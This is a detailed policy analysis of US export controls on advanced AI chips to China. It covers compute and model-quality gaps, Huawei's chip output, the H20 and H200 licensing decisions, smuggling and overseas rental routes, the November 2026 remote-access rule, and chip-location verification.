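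Chipmaking equipment most resembles the machine tools that CoCom controlled. A few machines can produce many useful goods, and the suppliers are in a handful of allied countries. The main difference is that Chinese companies compete in world markets and have been much better than Soviet factories at absorbing foreign technology, so the same control is likely to delay them for less time. Lind and Mastanduno add that China trades far more with America's allies than the Soviet Union did and worries them less, which makes a shared embargo harder to maintain.

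Export controls on AI chips resemble those on computers in the 1990s, including in their use of a speed threshold. But many of the military calculations that worried officials in the 1990s needed a fixed amount of computing power, so the controls lost their purpose once ordinary computers could do them. Developers of leading AI models want more computing power every year, so a chip that has fallen behind may leave its owner at a disadvantage even if it would have been impressive five years earlier. This makes a threshold more useful for preserving a lead than for preventing access to a particular capability.

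A data-centre operator in Malaysia that rents out computing and dislikes American limits on its customers has the same reason to look for non-American chips as a satellite buyer had to look for ITAR-free parts. For now the operator has fewer good alternatives. Europe already had a capable satellite industry in 1999, but no country outside the American supply chain makes comparable AI chips in large numbers. This American advantage will shrink if Chinese chips improve.

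Hosted models with strong cyber skills raise the same difficulty as intrusion software, since a defender looking for a flaw asks for much the same help as an attacker. A rule that defined the dangerous skill broadly would again restrict the people who fix flaws. But the developer of a hosted model is in a better position than the Wassenaar governments were, because it can check who its customers are and give trusted defenders more access than it gives strangers.

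Published weights are most like encryption. *Sovereign by necessity?* calls the parallel with frontier AI close, because software costs almost nothing to copy and experts can take their knowledge to whichever country pays them best. But running a large model requires hardware that PGP users never needed. Training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of money, whereas a graduate student could write Snuffle on his own. Governments therefore have a chance to act before a developer releases the weights, which they rarely had with encryption.

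## Have chip controls slowed AI development in China?

Since October 2022, the US government has tried to keep Chinese developers from getting the chips needed to train leading AI models. Four years later, China has far less computing power for AI than the United States, but its best models trail American ones by only months. Its chipmakers are growing quickly from a low base. Supporters and critics of the controls tend to cite only the facts that support their position.

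### Computing power

About 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The research group estimates such figures from customs records, company disclosures and satellite images. China's share includes chips that it makes itself. Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad presumably counts towards the country where the chips are located.

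Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total processing performance (TPP). It estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which would put that total at about 2 million. The total is uncertain, because the smuggling estimate alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. But Nvidia will probably ship around 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the gap with the United States is large on any of these figures.

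The gap also shows at individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power but 18 per cent of its electricity, so it needs about two and a half times as much power for each unit of computing.

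ChinaTalk (2026) reports, using Epoch AI's data, that the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. By 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶. American developers rarely publish their figures, but outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, were around 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times the largest Chinese total.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token (a word or part of one) for each parameter the model uses to process it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 33 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 3.3 × 10¹³, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Many Chinese models have far more parameters than that but use only a small fraction of them for each token. ChinaTalk points out that counting operations makes these models look weaker than they are.

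A developer with 10,000 Nvidia H200s could finish a run of this size (2 × 10²⁵ operations) in about 58 days. Each H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, so it can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The estimate assumes that the developer gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Several Chinese companies have more than enough chips for this, but they still face shortages because they also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers.

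### Model quality

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight models on cyber tasks.

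Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Both this and a seven-month lag can be true. If the leading model scores 96 out of 100 on a test and the follower scores 94, they look nearly equal, even if the leader passed 94 seven months ago.

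Developers' own results are less reliable because developers choose the tests. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and published its scores on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a commentator's blog post, reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Kimi K3 therefore lost to Fable 5, the strongest of the three, on most of the tests, even though Moonshot selected them.

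Chinese developers are only seven months behind despite having so little computing power, partly because catching up takes less of it than leading does. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told The Cipher Brief that pushing the frontier takes ever more computing power, while matching an old result takes less and less.

But falling computing requirements explain only part of the difference in computing use. If the computing needed for a given level of ability drops by two-thirds each year, a follower seven months behind would need a little over half of what the leader used, not a twenty-fifth. Either Chinese developers are saving computing in other ways, or the largest American runs added little to test scores. Distillation from American models and good engineering probably account for some of the difference. DeepSeek, for example, got competitive results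 from Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections to other chips, by carefully managing the traffic between chips.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how many people can use a model. A country with a tenth of the computing power might build an equally good model but be unable to run as many copies. Publishing the weights partly eases this shortage, because foreign users then run the model on their own hardware. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that outsiders had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. It argues that wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models despite their shortage of chips.

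### Chip production

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compared its output with Nvidia's in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 (median estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or 6 per cent at the top of the range. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature and its customers get less of their chips' theoretical speed.

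The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Before the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts.

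If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. These forecasts depend on guesses about factory yields and about how much memory Huawei's Chinese competitors will take, but even at the extremes of the estimated range for 2028, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as many H100-equivalents as Huawei.

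Chinese factories also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as Nvidia's supplier TSMC. Huawei compensates by connecting many more chips into one system. Its next system will link up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, though data will travel more slowly between distant chips.

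Huawei's chips have done worst at training. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it has since trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

Running a finished model is easier. DeepSeek plans to do this with at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the order would provide about as much computing power as Horinger has now.

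China's progress looks more impressive when measured by market share. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI chip sales in 2026, up from 45 per cent in 2025. TrendForce also expects shipments of those chips to grow by 83 per cent. For their share to double with that growth, the whole market must shrink slightly. Chinese makers are selling many more chips, but their share is rising this fast because Nvidia has almost left the market.

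CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the main effect of the controls has been to speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Chinese firms supplied 10 to 15 per cent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls tightened, and 35 per cent in 2025. Beijing had been pushing for self-sufficiency since 2014, but Chinese chipmakers preferred better foreign machines until they risked losing access to them. The timing supports the paper's argument, but most of the gains are probably in equipment for older kinds of chip, and they have not yet given Huawei the memory or the fast transistors it lacks.

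### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because there is no otherwise identical country without controls to compare with China. Even a comparison over time is difficult. Epoch AI's figures for the lag begin in 2023, after the first controls, so they cannot show whether the lag grew or shrank when the controls took effect.

Without controls, the lag might have been even shorter, or Chinese models might have taken the lead, so the short lag that critics often cite does not prove that the controls failed. The controls also took effect slowly. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800 until October 2023 and its H20 until April 2025, and chips bought then can still train models.

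Some leading Chinese models may also have been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China was not supposed to have. A recent study found numerical patterns in the models' published weights that suggest this, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. If so, the short lag is partly a result of weak enforcement, and is weaker evidence of what a well-enforced control would do.

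The compute gap is equally poor proof that the controls have worked, because American companies have more money to spend. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that both the export controls and limited capital had left Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, short of computing power.

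If the United States has received 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 and China 10 per cent, all other countries together have received the remaining 18 per cent, although most of them could buy American chips with few restrictions. China might therefore have ended up well behind the United States even without controls, but perhaps not this far behind, given the size of its technology companies.

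Prices are better evidence that the controls matter, because they show what Chinese companies would buy if they could. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers who pay such prices are limited by the supply of chips as well as by money. But the H200 price also reflects China's own import limits and possibly a wider memory shortage.

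Chinese executives complain about the controls too. After the US government restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in getting the rule relaxed, but he also has reasons not to tell investors that his company is falling behind.

The average lag puts a rough limit on how much the controls have slowed Chinese models so far. If Chinese models would otherwise have matched American ones, the controls have delayed them by about seven months. The delay could be longer only if China would have taken the lead. It is more likely to be shorter, since American companies had more money and an earlier start. The effect on computing power is probably much larger than the effect on models, and it may grow once Chinese chipmakers run out of stockpiled memory.

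### The H20 and H200 decisions

The United States has banned sales to China only of AI chips above a performance threshold, and Nvidia has designed slower chips to stay below it. Nvidia made one of these, the H20, after the United States tightened the rules in October 2023.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the next quarter, and it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In July the administration changed its mind and promised licences. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales.

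This agreement was legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The government could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, and that a chip shipped from Taiwan to China is not exported from any state. The legal question mattered less once Chinese officials began discouraging companies from buying the H20. They summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the chip, and Nvidia denied building in any.

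In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the much faster H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, or reduce the supply available to those customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

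Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive. The government can legally tax imports but not exports. Because these chips enter the country only to be re-exported, a court could decide that the tariff is in substance an export tax. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the services the exporter used. The 25 per cent tariff is vulnerable for the same reason. However, the companies best placed to sue want the sales to continue.

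*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that in July 2026 more Chinese companies had American licences to buy the H200, but deliveries were still negligible. Beijing was now the obstacle. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that month that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese chips to run their models.

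The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each licensed company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) reported that this meant Hong Kong for most of the chips, and that Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run them.

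People who spoke to Reuters said that by November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips. She did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

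The reported sales of $2.4 billion are hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000 chips. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stockpile in Hong Kong, or the figure of 600,000 may be wrong.

### Is a weaker chip safer than none?

A chip can be weak by one measure and strong by another. The table compares the two Nvidia chips with Huawei's best current chip and Nvidia's B300, which the United States does not allow China to buy.

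| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 16,000 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H200's processing performance but 83 per cent of its memory bandwidth. Training depends mainly on processing performance, while running a finished model depends more on bandwidth because the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each new token. The US threshold therefore limited the H20's usefulness for training much more than its usefulness for running models.

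Supporters of chip sales to China argue that a ban helps Huawei. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said that keeping American chips out of China would benefit Chinese chipmakers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in January that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In effect, they want Chinese developers to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and funding its research.

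Memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, and Chinese demand exceeds what it can supply, so for now it would probably sell its whole output even if Nvidia were selling in China too. There is a stronger case that competition from Nvidia would slow Huawei's software development. Huawei's programming tools improve when leading developers use them and report problems, and developers who can get Nvidia chips have less reason to do that. Competition for customers will also matter more to Huawei later in the decade if Chinese memory production grows as planned.

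But Beijing can decide how dependent its companies become on American chips. It wanted them to buy H200s only for training, the task that Chinese chips do worst, and to use domestic chips for everything else. Sales on those terms give the United States little leverage, because China gets help where it most needs it and Huawei keeps a protected market in which to improve.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support the comparison, since three million H200s is more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026. The Council also says Huawei could not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. This looks exaggerated, because a hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's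 estimate of Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia will ship this year.

Actual sales have been far below three million. The 200,000 chips that Beijing reportedly considered approving would equal about a quarter of Huawei's output for 2026, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong about two-thirds. A smaller number of chips could still matter if one developer had them all. With 100,000 H200s in one place, a company could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about a month, which no Chinese developer is known to have done.

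Under the break-even formula, a ban is easier to justify when the buyer can't replace the chips it loses. As long as memory supply limits Huawei's production, a Chinese company that can't buy an H200 can get a Huawei chip only if another Chinese company goes without. China therefore replaces few of the chips it is refused, unless it smuggles them or rents computing abroad. Beijing was already paying for self-sufficiency, so refusing the H200 probably causes little extra investment. Both points favour refusing the H200 for the next few years, but they would matter less if Huawei solved its memory problem or if the most important advances in AI came after 2030.

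The case against selling the H20 was weaker, because Huawei's newest chip has the same bandwidth and more than three times the processing performance. But Huawei cannot make enough of these chips, so even H20s would have added to the computing power available in China, especially for running models. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that no chip above a clear performance threshold should go to countries of concern, whatever the buyer says it is for. Such a threshold is simple to enforce, but it does not limit how many slower chips a buyer can order.

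In October 2026 Reuters reported that three Chinese companies (ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent) had ordered over 3 million units of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card slow enough to export under the US rules. At list price, the orders came to more than $35 billion, over 14 times Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China in the latest quarter. Graphics cards are harder to combine for a large training run, but they can run finished models, and a limit on the speed of each chip doesn't limit how many a company can buy.

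## How do restricted chips and computing power still reach restricted users?

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have two main ways to use them anyway. They can buy chips resold in breach of US rules, usually through a third country, or they can rent computing power from a data centre abroad. Resale to China has needed a licence since October 2022, so smuggling is a failure of enforcement. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

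### Resale through third countries

Smuggling usually begins with a sale that looks legal. A company in a country with few restrictions orders servers and names itself as the final user. It or a later buyer then sends them on to China. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to distributors and data-centre companies, so it may never deal with the person who breaks the law.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, used a probabilistic model to combine guesses about several uncertain quantities into a range of possible totals. Their evidence included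 reports by six news outlets, one of which described a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. They also looked at sellers' advertisements, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but sellers can exaggerate, and CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, which is close to the bottom of the estimate's range, so most of the uncertainty is about undetected smuggling. If the median is right, smuggling gave China about half as much computing power as it bought legally or made itself.

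The two estimates are compatible. The CNAS figure counts chips over one year, while Epoch AI's covers everything up to the end of 2025 and counts one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as more than two H100s. Smuggling also seems to have been heavy in 2025. In *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times investigation, Wu and Olcott (2025) found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months, based on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals.

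Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The gap fits smuggling, because the exporter has to deceive officials but the Chinese importer often does not. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for 80,000 chips. But the two countries may also record the same trade differently. If a Malaysian server goes to China through Hong Kong, for example, Malaysia may list Hong Kong as the destination while China lists Malaysia as the origin.

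The criminal cases vary widely in size. In November 2025, US prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The next month, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme, and that the defendants showed inspectors dummy machines in place of the real ones.

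A breach of US export rules is not necessarily a crime in other countries. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Such a charge depends on someone having lied, so it would not apply to a reseller who was never asked who the users would be.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, has attracted suspicion over both routes. It rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), an Associated Press report. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments confirm a criminal investigation.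 Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The dates in the joint statement show how slowly enforcement can move. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected the company's premises that year. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list by June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, diplomacy rather than a lack of evidence caused part of the delay.

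### Renting computing power abroad

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software that a foreign customer could use on an American server but not download. This position made sense when cloud customers mostly stored files and ran websites, but less so once they wanted to train AI models.

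The amount of rented computing is even less certain than the amount of smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including what its companies rent abroad, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a total of about 2 million. The difference between the two totals can't be used to estimate rented computing, because they come from different methods and their ranges overlap too much. According to ChinaTalk, rented computing and chips from Chinese companies together make up most of its total.

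### The data-centre rule of November 2026

Whether a data centre's chips need a licence now depends partly on whom the centre serves. This change comes from an interim final rule on rented computing that BIS released on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

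Suppose a data centre in Norway orders more H100s, and some of its customers are Chinese. These chips do not always need a licence to go to Norway, but the supplier needs one if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the centre can provide these companies with the computing power of 759 H100s, or about 220 of Nvidia's faster B300s, without crossing the threshold.

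A developer running 759 H100s at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would need about two years to match the largest known Chinese training runs, which took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A run one-twentieth that size would take 38 days. A developer under the threshold could therefore train small models, adapt existing ones and serve a moderate number of users, but would find it impractical to train a leading model at one rented site. WilmerHale notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let companies ship more than twice the computing power of 759 H100s without a licence, as a small order.

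The operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between two buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work and resources as if they were one centre, even if their only connection is digital. Large training runs need their chips to exchange data constantly, so this rule catches most attempts to split one between sites. It is less effective against a company that rents 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators to answer users' questions, because each question can go to a different site.

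The restrictions cover any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 24 countries under a US arms embargo, wherever it signs its contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the 24 countries. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Oslo counts as Chinese under this rule, but a Norwegian company's office in Shanghai doesn't.

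BIS also counts computing power that someone else uses for a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, this includes computing power used by a customer from an unrestricted country to train models for a Chinese company, help train them or provide models to it. Providing models is such a broad category that a French start-up that rents 1,000 chips in Norway and sells translation software to a Chinese retailer could arguably put the data centre over the threshold.

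To show that it did not know about restricted customers, a supplier must obtain information about the centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each one. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review (2026) describes the refusal as a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before shipping. A lack of information therefore no longer protects the supplier, as it often does when the law punishes only what a company knew.

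BIS also says an older rule already required a licence for chips going to a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power, however small the centre is. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, with good reason, given BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014. But a cautious supplier now has to apply both tests. The table shows how they would work for a centre in Norway ordering more H100s.

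| What the centre will provide | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 5,000 chips to a Chinese company | No | 7.9 million TPP and a tenth of the centre |
| 1,000 of 5,000 chips to a Chinese company | Yes | 15.8 million TPP |
| 600 of 1,000 chips to a Chinese company | Yes, according to BIS | Only 9.5 million TPP, but more than half of the centre |
| 500 chips to a Chinese company at each of two linked centres | Yes | 15.8 million TPP in total |
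| 2,000 of 10,000 chips to an Indian company training a model for a Chinese one | Yes | 31.6 million TPP used for a Chinese company |
| 5,000 of 20,000 chips to a Chinese video platform, only to rank videos | No, if the supplier reports it | Exemption for recommender systems |

Lawyers also read the threshold differently. WilmerHale describes BIS as adding up what all restricted customers at a site receive, while Katten advises operators to keep a separate tally for each group of related customers. If BIS counted each group separately, ten unrelated Chinese customers could each rent 750 chips from the same centre. Operators would be wise to assume that BIS combines the totals until it says otherwise.

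The last row of the table reflects an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption covers only systems that rank, filter or suggest things, and A&O Shearman notes that it excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. An online shop would therefore lose the exemption if it used the same chips to write product descriptions. The exemption could be hard to enforce because only the operator is in a position to notice if a chip that ranks videos during the day trains a language model at night.

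Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", so they risk losing their supply of new chips. BIS did not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that it includes anything above 12 million TPP. BIS is also unclear about recommender systems. Katten points out that it exempts them in one passage but says in another that their operators need a licence after the 90 days.

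### Countries where the chips themselves need a licence

In the five newly added countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), the chips need a licence whatever their use. BIS decides applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials. The exemption for recipients with a US headquarters or parent does not cover the data-centre test, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs permission to provide 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer.

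The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also warns countries that "tolerate evasion". Washington could restrict imports from them, require more licences or put their companies on the Entity List. This gives governments a reason to police resale themselves, but a government that tries to stop smugglers, fails and then loses access to American chips may decide there was no point in trying.

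Summaries of the rule disagree about whether the United Arab Emirates' licence requirement is new. It predates the rule, although Holland & Knight lists the country among the destinations with a new requirement. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a more favourable group but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati government agencies can receive the chips without a licence, but this exception does not cover government-owned companies. Certain American AI companies and two Emirati ones are also exempt, though the Emirati companies must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The November rule left these exceptions in place. None of them removes licence requirements based on end use, so an approved company in Abu Dhabi still cannot freely rent 1,000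 H100s to a Chinese developer.

### Early reactions

Singapore's government said it was discussing the rule's scope with American officials and looking for ways to help legitimate companies keep their access to chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia said that since July 2025 it had required permits to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. It was also checking whether the company Speedmatrix had lawfully re-exported chips it had imported. Greg Poling, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects companies in the region to find it "progressively harder" to work with both American and Chinese technology firms.

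That pressure may be weaker than it sounds, because a Malaysian operator can still serve Chinese customers below the threshold or apply for a licence above it. BIS decides those applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The strength of the pressure will depend largely on how many it approves, which nobody could know in the first weeks.

Some members of Congress want to give the policy a firmer legal basis. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported such legislation, which suggests that officials once thought they needed it. A company challenging the rule in court would probably cite that support. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

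### Checking the customer

Customer checks are the cheapest remedy and the only one that deals directly with renting. An operator can ask who owns a customer, what it intends to do and who will use the results, then compare the answers with how the customer uses the chips. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, a pattern quite different from that of a website answering visitors. In January 2026, BIS required H200 buyers to carry out screening meant to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to a rule in the Federal Register.

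The checks depend on how motivated the operator is to do them well. A data centre that earns much of its revenue from one Chinese customer has little reason to investigate that customer's ownership thoroughly, and a shell company with a local director can pass a superficial check. The threat of losing future chips gives operators some reason to be careful, but it is weakest for an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

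Operators also have reasonable objections. To satisfy an American supplier, a Malaysian company may have to reveal who its customers are and who controls them, and the supplier must be able to pass that information to the US government. Customers may regard the information as a trade secret, and local privacy law may protect some of it. A government in the region could reduce the problem by doing the checks itself and certifying the operators that pass, if Washington trusted the certificates.

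Inspectors can look for missing chips by visiting a data centre and comparing serial numbers with sales records, though a smuggler might set up dummy servers, as alleged in the New York indictment. Power use is harder to fake. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips draw up to about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If a centre that imported that many chips never draws more than 3 megawatts, most of the chips are either idle or somewhere else.

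### Verifying a chip's location

A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server nearby sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

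This method's strength is that a smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a distant chip can't appear to be close. However, someone who extracted the chip's key could answer on its behalf from another machine. A slow answer may come from a congested network, and a chip that doesn't answer may be in storage, broken or kept off the internet for security. The method also works poorly near borders, since a data centre in northern Vietnam is closer to parts of southern China than to most trusted servers. Most importantly, it detects resale but not renting, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese developer uses over a network would pass every test.

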